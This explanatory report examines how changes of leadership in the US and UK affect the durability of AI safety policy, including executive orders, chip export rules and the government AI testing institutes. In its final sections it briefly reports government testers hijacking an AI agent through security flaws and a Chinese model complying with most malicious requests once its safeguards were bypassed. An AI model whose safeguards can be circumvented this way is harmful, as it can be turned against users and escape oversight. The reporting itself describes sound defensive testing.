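# How changes in national government affect long-run AI safety policy

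## AI safety policy and the ways a government can change

AI safety policy is government action meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Such harm could come from an AI system that helps someone engineer a pathogen, or from one that its developers can no longer control. Most of the policy concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the few companies that build them.

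Governments paid little attention to AI safety before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 298 AI-related bills introduced in the US Congress between 2017 and mid-2024, 183 of them after ChatGPT's release. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by then. Most safety policy in the United States and the United Kingdom is therefore only a few years old, and both countries have changed leaders in that time, Britain twice. Anyone who wants today's policies to matter in 2040 has to plan for several more changes of leadership.

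### The instruments

The most direct instrument is testing, in which government staff examine a model for dangerous abilities. The United Kingdom set up a body for this in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Governments can also require companies to report what they know to the authorities or the public. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish how they follow good safety practice. It also creates a channel for them to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and sets civil penalties for violations (TechBriefly, 2025).

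Liability lets injured people claim money from the developer after the damage is done, which gives the developer a reason to be careful beforehand. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that three members of the US House of Representatives were circulating in early December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is also not law. The MONITOR Act is an example of release approval, since a company would need permission before it released an advanced model.

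The United States has no licence requirement but has an executive order from June 2026, a president's written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. The order sets up a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press noted. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because in the same month the administration used export controls to force two models by Anthropic, a leading developer, out of public access. If that is right, a policy's wording is a poor guide to how strictly a government applies it.

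Export controls on chips restrict access to the hardware that companies need to train frontier models. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred American companies from selling to SMIC, China's leading state-owned chipmaker, without a licence. It also stopped approving licences for equipment that makes chips at the 10-nanometre node and below, which advanced AI systems use. According to Brookings, the aim was to counter China's military modernisation, so the controls are only partly safety policy. They give a government some influence over who can build the most powerful systems, but they require cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, which also make key equipment.

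The last instrument is the international agreement. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. China was among the participants.

### Four kinds of change

A change of government usually means that a new party comes to power. In Britain this happened on 5 July 2024, when Labour's Keir Starmer replaced the Conservative Rishi Sunak. Starmer (2024), in *Keir Starmer's first speech as Prime Minister*, said the country had voted decisively for change. In the United States it happened on 20 January 2025, when the Republican Donald Trump succeeded the Democrat Joe Biden. New ministers and agency heads bring a new programme and often a promise to undo something their predecessors did.

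A party can also replace its leader while it stays in power. Starmer announced his resignation in June 2026, and Andy Burnham, until recently the mayor of Greater Manchester, took office on 20 July without a general election. Of the 403 Labour members of parliament, 379 had nominated him, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). The effect of such a change on policy is hard to predict. The House of Lords Library (2026), which briefs members of the upper house, wrote before a debate that September that it was unclear how far Burnham would pursue the previous Labour government's objectives. He kept its fiscal rules but cancelled its £1.8 billion digital identity programme within weeks of taking office, to pay for a tax cut on household electricity. That a new leader comes from the same party is therefore weak evidence that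 any particular policy will continue.

When a leader's party loses the legislature, the leader stays in office but can no longer count on passing bills, and opponents gain the power to investigate and to bargain over money. Trump, for example, remains president after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections.

Reorganisation of departments is the least visible of the four. It is included because a policy needs a responsible minister, a budget and staff, and a reorganisation can alter all of these without a vote on the policy itself. It is not strictly a change of government, since the same people may hold power before and after. Burnham's government, for instance, announced the abolition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions are to go to other departments.

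These changes tend to happen together. Britain got a new leader and a departmental reorganisation in the same summer, and the United States got a new Senate majority and a new president within three weeks in January 2025. When a policy ends shortly afterwards, it is hard to tell which change ended it.

| Country | Period | Head of government | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2023 to 20 January 2025 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Republican House; Democratic Senate until January 2025, Republican after |
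| United States | From 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Republican House and Senate; Democrats take over both in January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 25 October 2022 to 5 July 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Conservative majority |
| United Kingdom | 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Labour majority |
| United Kingdom | From 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Labour majority, from the 2024 election |

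### Presidential and parliamentary systems

In the United States' presidential system, the president serves a fixed four-year term and voters elect Congress separately. A bill must pass the House and the Senate, and then either get the president's signature or win a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point, because some person or body can block a change in law there. Since veto points protect existing law, a new AI safety law is hard to pass and would be about as hard to repeal.

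Under the divided government that followed the 2026 midterms, the Democrats can obstruct President Trump or extract concessions from him, but they don't have enough power to write a new policy over his objection. In an interview published the day before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won Congress. After they won, NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) concluded that hardly any bill would become law without his support. But the two parties will have to agree on the 12 annual spending bills that fund the government, and any new cabinet member will need votes from some Democratic senators.

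Because Congress is so often deadlocked, presidents act through the agencies they control. Brookings observed in 2024 that the White House had steered American AI policy in the absence of legislation, and that this made the policy particularly vulnerable to a change of president. However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing through the June 2026 order without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. A president acting alone can quickly set up voluntary arrangements and can use powers that Congress has already granted, such as those over exports, but a successor can usually drop these just as quickly.

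In the British parliamentary system, a prime minister governs for as long as a majority in the House of Commons allows it, and the same majority passes the laws. Labour's 403 seats out of 650 would be enough to pass an AI safety act that the leadership wanted, or to repeal one. British statutes have less procedural protection than American ones, and their survival depends more on whether the next majority wants to repeal them.

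The other difference is timing. An American president's term ends on a date known years ahead. Starmer had long said that he would serve a full five years, but he left after two, when Labour had lost more than 1,000 seats in local elections and many in his party had asked him to go. Burnham is the seventh British prime minister in ten years. The United States changed president three times in that decade, and each change put a new party in the White House, whereas only one of the British changes, in July 2024, brought a new party to power. So American policy made by the president alone can swing widely at known intervals, while British policy is exposed to more frequent, mostly smaller swings at dates nobody can plan for. Two countries over ten years are a thin basis for a general rule about the two systems, especially since the decade was unusually turbulent in Britain.

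### Tractability and durability

Tractability is how much progress on a policy a given amount of effort can be expected to bring. It is easily confused with durability, which is how long a policy stays in force and keeps its effect.

The tractability of AI safety policy changes with the political climate. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses the international AI summits as her main example. The first, held in Britain in November 2023, was called the "AI Safety Summit", but by early 2025, in Paris, the name had become the "AI Action Summit". Whittlestone suggests that advocates prepare blueprints for regulation that is not yet politically tractable, so that they are ready when interest returns. This advice assumes that an unchanged proposal can be infeasible one year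 and feasible another.

An executive order is quick to issue but can be less durable than a statute. Biden's October 2023 order on AI needed only one signature, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An order from Trump's first term created the American AI Initiative, a programme of principles for federal work on AI. Congress later put the initiative into a statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which remained in force when Biden took office. CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code includes Biden's order in the notes beneath the act.

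The comparison somewhat overstates how much longer a policy lasts because it is a statute. The 2020 act is mostly about research, training and coordination, which few politicians oppose, whereas Biden's order required companies to share safety test results and the Republican platform had promised to repeal it. Some of the difference in lifespan surely comes from the content. How easy a policy is to revoke is also a poor guide to whether anyone will want to revoke it. Chip export controls, for example, rest largely on executive decisions that a new president could reverse, yet Biden kept the controls he inherited from Trump and made them much stricter.

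The distinction matters to someone deciding where to put effort, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a year's work gives an executive order that would last 15 months a 50% chance of adoption, or a statute that would last 40 years a 5% chance. On average, the work produces seven and a half months of policy if spent on the order and two years if spent on the statute, though the order is ten times as likely to be adopted. This calculation values a year of policy in the 2060s the same as a year now, which is disputable. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI advances. If the dangerous period is close, a weak policy that starts immediately may be worth more than a strong one that starts late.

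Two questions remain. The first is which parts of AI safety policy depend on who leads the government and which would have been much the same under anyone. The second is how to tell them apart over decades, when only one of the possible governments ever takes office.

A Brookings forecast from before the 2024 election illustrates the difficulty. Brookings predicted that a second Trump administration would keep attending to the extreme harms of AI but pay less attention to civil rights. The first part looked wrong in early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. It looked much better by June 2026, when Trump signed an order on the review of frontier models. Trump was president on both dates, and nobody can observe what Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, would have done by either of them.

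## Executive orders and voluntary agreements

Most of what the US government had done about frontier models depended on executive actions by Biden or voluntary commitments by companies, so Trump's return to office in January 2025 put it at risk. The measures that survived mostly had a basis in statute or suited the new president.

### How an order takes effect and how it ends

The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. According to the Congressional Research Service guide *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an order has the force of law only when the president issues it under a power granted by Article II of the Constitution or delegated by Congress in a statute.

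An official in an agency or the White House usually writes the first draft of an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which coordinates policy for the president, sends the draft to interested agencies, commonly for three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check that it is legal, and the president signs it. This process goes back to John F. Kennedy's 1962 order, and a president who skips it faces no legal penalty.

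An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it with a new order. In 1992 George H. W. Bush made most federal contractors post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009, each within about a month of taking office. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia.

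Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions to agencies, but not necessarily what agencies did in response. A regulation an agency has already issued stays in force until the agency repeals it, usually after public notice and comment. Published guidance stays in circulation until someone withdraws it. A proposed regulation is not binding. The statute the order relied on remains, so a later president can use it again.

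On 20 January 2025, Trump signed order 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order, number 14110, along with many other orders listed in a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later, in order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), he told three White House advisers to review every action taken under 14110 and identify any that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, but only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". An executive order cannot exempt an agency from a statute or from the procedure for repealing a regulation.

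### What became of order 14110

The best-known provision was a reporting duty, which Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report their training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. They also had to report how they protected their model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

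In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a regulation to formalize the reporting duty, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter, according to AGORA's 2024 summary in its database of AI laws and policies. Biden left office before BIS finished the regulation, so when Trump revoked the order, the instruction to collect reports ended and there was no regulation to repeal. If BIS had finished in 2024, the new administration would have had to repeal the rule publicly or openly decline to enforce it, which might have delayed the end of the duty by some months. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, a later president could restore the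 duty about as quickly as Trump ended it.

The checks on cloud customers had a firmer legal basis, but they didn't last either. A foreign developer can rent American computing power over the internet without importing chips. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to verify their customers' identity. Biden relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. Trump had extended that emergency to cloud services in Executive Order 13984, signed the day before his first term ended.

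BIS published its proposal on 29 January 2024, as Baker Botts reported in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. It was still a proposal in March 2025, when AGORA collected the text for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump's own order still offered a legal basis for at least the identity checks, but that authority is of little use if nobody in office wants to exercise it.

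Rules about the government's own use of AI fared better. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based agencies' duty to report how they use AI on the Advancing American AI Act, order 14110 and an OMB memorandum. After the revocation, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cited the same act, but replaced order 14110 with order 13960, which Trump had signed in 2020, and the old memorandum with one from his second term. Agencies must still compile an inventory of their AI uses every year. The statute would have preserved the duty even under a president who opposed it, but Trump had ordered something similar himself, so this case can't show how much the statute mattered. These inventories also do little to address the dangers of frontier models.

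Biden's order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American industry, 270 days to produce guidelines on safe development and testing, including a supplement on generative AI to its existing framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the supplement in July 2024. It remained available after the order was revoked, and companies can still follow it. NIST's guidelines on preventing misuse of the most powerful models were still in draft when Biden left office. All of this guidance was voluntary. The order would have given some of it legal weight by requiring companies to report how their models did in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, but that reporting duty ended with the revocation. NIST's testing body for frontier models continued under a new name.

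In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. Other companies joined later. These commitments were voluntary and had no legal form that a president could revoke. No agency could punish a company just for breaking its promises, so most of the pressure to comply came from a White House that cared whether companies did. Such a promise can outlast a government if the company has its own reasons to keep it, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding stricter rules. A change of government mostly affects the threat of stricter rules, which companies had less reason to expect from the White House after January 2025.

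### Chip export rules as a test of the national-security label

Many people believe that policies framed as national security survive a change of president because both parties support them. Chip export controls seem to be good evidence for this, since Biden kept and tightened the ones he inherited, but the second Trump term is a harder test.

In Biden's last week, BIS published two chip rules on consecutive days. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the first tier needed no licence to buy advanced chips, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule also covered certain model weights. The Due Diligence Rule added vetting and reporting requirements for companies that make, package and test advanced chips.

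On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply fully with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The research firm Kharon reported that BIS argued the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. The Due Diligence Rule remained in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

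Both rules came from the same office in the same week, covered the same kind of chip and were justified on national security grounds, so that justification cannot explain why only one survived. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 also rested on a national-defence statute, and it did not last. The Diffusion Rule more likely failed because it restricted sales to friendly countries, which gave it opponents in American industry and foreign governments.

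The older controls on China survived, though the administration tightened some and loosened others. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that licence requirements from 2023 still applied to companies headquartered in China, even where they operated elsewhere, as BTW Media reported in *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The administration had added restrictions on some companies' AI chips in April 2025. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain advanced chips bound for China. It also suspended a rule on companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, less than two months after publishing it, because of trade negotiations with China. Miller Chevalier, a law firm, describes a broader shift towards using export controls for foreign policy rather than for national security alone. The controls on China probably lasted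 because Trump had started them and shared their aim, though he still used them in bargaining.

At the end of June 2026 the Diffusion Rule was still formally in force, but BIS was not enforcing it. BIS had withdrawn a draft replacement in March and had not formally rescinded the original. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* compares this to discarding a working toaster before buying another, and points out that without the rule no US export control would restrict renting out computing power as such. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, BIS did warn at the time that supplying chips or cloud support to train Chinese companies' models might need a licence if the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Still, with the cloud customer checks unfinished, much of Biden's effort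 to control remote access to chips had come to nothing.

### How long executive orders last

Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, which is short for an executive order. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method estimates a hazard rate, the chance per year that an order still in force ends, and how it varies with the order and the political climate. In the version she used, the Cox model, the hazard at age t is

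h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline, each x is a feature such as the order's legal basis and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. A feature therefore multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age.

A page of study notes on Knowt, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, gives Thrower's main estimates. Orders issued under divided government had a 20% lower hazard of being revoked. The hazard was 30% lower for orders based on recent statutory authority and 24% lower for orders on foreign policy. It was higher when a president from the opposing party was in office. If the hazard were normally 2% a year, a 30% reduction would lower it to 1.4%, and about 57% of orders would still be in force after 40 years instead of about 45%.

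Thrower attributes the effect of divided government to compromise, since a president who faces a hostile Congress issues a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she also attributes the effect to the higher quality of orders made under such conflict.

By these measures, Executive Order 14110 had decent prospects. Republicans held the House when Biden signed it, and its strongest provisions used powers that Congress had delegated, although the statute dated from 1950 and so was not recent. But the next president came from the other party, whose platform had promised to repeal the order. A single order can't disprove an average pattern, and in this case the disagreement between the two presidents evidently outweighed the other factors.

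There is also reason to trust disagreement between presidents more than the other factors. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked Thrower's data and found that a single order accounts for about 23% of the revocations. Ronald Reagan used it in 1986 to revoke more than 360 orders, all of them "obsolete or inactive" according to the White House. Leaving out this housekeeping weakens Thrower's main estimates. Lowande and Poznansky also corrected errors, including 65 orders credited to the wrong revoking president, and her original model still gave similar results. When they varied the control variables, however, they could make the effect of each main political factor positive, negative or statistically insignificant, although disagreement held up best.

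Lowande and Poznansky's study covers nearly 6,500 executive orders from 1937 to January 2021, about 75% of which had never been revoked. They argue that many orders have results that a successor cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty, such as orders that sell land, move equipment or assign staff to a new purpose. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had passed on to local police. The Defense Department scrapped most of the returned equipment, so little changed when Trump revoked the order in 2017. Lowande and Poznansky classify 41% of orders as hard to undo, mostly by matching phrases in the titles. Among non-ceremonial orders, presidents had revoked 21% of this group and 30% of the rest.

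Order 14110 was mostly reversible because Biden used it to tell agencies to write guidance, propose rules and collect information, none of which commits land, buildings or equipment. Trump could not undo the knowledge this work produced, mainly published guidance and officials' experience. The closest thing to a physical asset was a plan for the Energy Department to develop tools and facilities for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. If the order had put more money into such facilities, it would have been harder to reverse, although a later president could still have repurposed them.

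The 75% figure is too optimistic as a guide to AI policy. It includes orders that no longer do anything, like those that Reagan cleared away. Orders with hard-to-reverse results were also in the majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about a fifth since Reagan's time. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that follows up Thrower's study, counts amendments as well as revocations and finds that presidents had altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013.

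Presidents may also be revoking more of their predecessors' orders. According to the same manuscript, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Trump's list of revocations of 20 January 2025 had at least 59 entries. If later presidents follow that example, hazard rates estimated from data up to 2013 will be too low.

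### When an order strengthens its own supporters

Lawyers would say that statutes outlast executive orders because they are harder to repeal. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* adds an explanation based on the strength of a policy's supporters rather than its legal status. A group strong enough to get a statute through Congress is usually strong enough to defend it later. A weak group has to settle for an order from a friendly president, and it is often still weak when a hostile president takes office. The order then survives only if it made the group stronger while in force. This is a form of policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival.

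Foster's main example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal law against cannabis markets that states had legalised, and a legal industry grew. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but enforcement had not visibly resumed two years later. In contrast, Republican presidents since Reagan have banned aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, and each Democratic president has lifted the ban. Neither imposing the ban nor lifting it seems to have given its supporters much new power.

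In Foster's formal model, policy is a point on a line and the status quo is 0. One group, L, wants policy further left and another, R, further right. For AI safety, left can stand for stricter rules. In the first period the president leans left, while Congress prefers a point c to the right of anything the president would choose. In the second period a new president shares Congress's preference, which is the hardest case for L. A president acting alone can move policy at most a distance d from the status quo, while a statute can move it any distance.

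Both groups spend their whole budgets on pressure. If L starts with a budget of a and R with a budget of b, Congress behaves as if its preferred point were c + b − a. L gets a statute if that point lies further left than −d. If it doesn't, and L is not too weak to hold the president's support, the president issues an order that moves policy to −d. That order then changes the budgets. In the simplest version L gains βd and R loses the same amount, where β is the strength of the feedback. Policy in the second period ends up at

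x = c + b − a − 2βd

and the order survives if x is further left than −d, which requires

β > (c + d + b − a) / 2d.

If L's budget is 3, then under Foster's illustrative values of c = 1, d = 0.5 and b = 2, it cannot get a statute, which would require more than 3.5. It instead gets an order that moves policy to −0.5. Without feedback, the next government returns policy to 0, but the order survives if β is above 0.5. If β is 0.8, for instance, policy moves to −0.8, further than the first president could move it alone.

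The origins of Executive Order 14110 fit this model well, since a sympathetic president acted where Congress had not. The groups that wanted more from the reporting rule included nonprofits without industry backing. One of these was the Future of Life Institute, whose *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for company employees and a registry of chips. The think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a role for outside evaluators and civil society groups.

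The order lacked positive feedback. Reporting to the Commerce Department gave these organisations no new income, and the companies bore the cost. Feedback also had very little time to develop, since Trump revoked the order before the reporting regulation was final, whereas cannabis businesses had years to grow. Feedback may even have been negative, because the order gave Republicans something to campaign against. When Foster's model allows for backlash, orders still need positive feedback above a certain level to survive. The model therefore predicts that a hostile successor would reverse order 14110.

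This only weakly supports the model. Trump had promised to revoke the order and could do so easily, which alone would explain the revocation. The model also assumes that only policy changes the groups' budgets, but AI companies grew far richer in these years for commercial reasons. If they use that wealth against regulation, a future order will need stronger feedback to survive. The controls on China needed no feedback to survive because the next president did not oppose them.

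Foster's argument suggests how a president could design a longer-lasting AI safety order. The evaluators in IAPS's proposal could be a constituency for such an order. If the order required companies to pay independent firms to test their models, those firms would lose revenue when a new president revoked it, and they would lobby to keep it. They would also have an interest in keeping tests that bring in fees, whether or not the tests reduce the danger.

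## Government institutes that test AI models

The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models in November 2023, and both institutes have continued under later governments. The British institute, UK AISI, has operated under three prime ministers from two parties and has lost its parent department. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), continued after Trump revoked the executive order that had given it much of its work. Neither institute began with its own statute, so a new government could have closed it without a vote in the legislature. Both governments instead renamed their institutes and changed their tasks.

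### UK AISI under three prime ministers

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's staff tested new models for dangerous abilities, researched ways to make models safer and advised ministers. They could not order companies to do anything, and developers gave them early access to models voluntarily.

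Labour's victory in July 2024 changed little at first. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. He added a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle made the announcement three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and some critics took it as an attempt to please Washington. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since Sunak's time, said its focus had been on security from the start. The institute's later work mostly supports Hogarth. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), which has little to do with ordinary crime.

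Burnham's abolition of the science department in 2026 was potentially a bigger shock. Most of the science brief went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its science minister wrote in September that it was now responsible for ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research (McDonald, 2026). Responsibility for AI went largely to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has his office there, though a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee addressed him at both departments (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

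UK AISI seems to have moved to the Cabinet Office too. The Cabinet Office answered press questions about the institute in September and announced its new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also advises the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security. But the institute's website still listed the old science department as its parent on 30 November, when it posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute kept testing models through these months, so its daily work evidently did not depend much on which department it belonged to.

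The institute has also kept its resources. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said it had more than a hundred technical experts. He also said that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because of AI's importance. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

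In a letter dated 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

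That day, Burnham presented four principles for international talks: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He said that the institute's advice was one reason for them, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He also credited Sunak with founding the institute. This is striking continuity, especially as de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI. It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because the letter supported something the prime minister wanted to do. A better test would be whether the institute could publish a finding that embarrassed him.

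### A release without British testing

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to some American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week, so it had not lost access to American models in general.

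Anthropic faced no penalty because no British law required it to submit the model. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still collaborating closely with industry partners, including Anthropic. A testing body that relies on companies to share their models voluntarily has good reason to avoid criticizing them publicly.

The problem soon affected OpenAI too. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered models the companies had launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5. The official's account is consistent with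 the British test of Astra if American officials had finished testing that model first.

The White House dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. On 3 December, a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). This was a fair description of the situation in December, but it did not mention what had happened in September.

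The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee the institute access to new models. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain a model and to restrict or halt its deployment. They also point out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Starmer's government had planned to make testing compulsory, but the plan lapsed.

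A compulsory testing law might not have helped in September. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so a law that applied to models released there would not have covered it. A broader law would have forced Anthropic to choose between two governments, and the American one had more power over the company, as that summer's export controls on an earlier generation of the model had shown. The committee itself notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A legal duty would probably work better against a company that was merely reluctant than against one following instructions from Washington.

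British testing therefore depends on who governs in Washington as well as in London. Trump's party or personality may not explain the request, because any president might want to see a model with dangerous cyber abilities before a foreign government does, even a friendly one.

The arrangement is voluntary for the company in other ways too. Anthropic had redacted parts of an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up its research, and in late November the committee's chair asked the company about the evaluation. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to supply the redacted parts because they were commercially sensitive. She conceded that the redactions made the work harder for others to verify, and said in the same letter that Anthropic greatly valued its work with UK AISI.

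### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. She placed it within NIST, the standards agency, and its early work included guidance that the order required. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, much less than the British taskforce's £100 million, although the British money was for more than one year.

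In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. Committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills that would have given the American institute a statutory basis, but neither became law.

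Trump's revocation of order 14110 in January 2025 did not close the institute, because the Commerce Department had created it and the order had only assigned it tasks. But its future looked doubtful for some months. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, and much of the institute's staff had been hired recently.

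In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess AI systems from rival countries and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

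The agreements with the companies survived this change. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's computer or online. By combining the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, the testers could take control of it about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers were doing much the same work as they would have done under the old name, and their result suggests that the government was still interested in testing.

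CAISI's publications changed more. The institute's best-known reports under Biden covered American models, whereas its first major evaluation under the new name examined models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This was useful safety information, but the administration was also happy to have it published.

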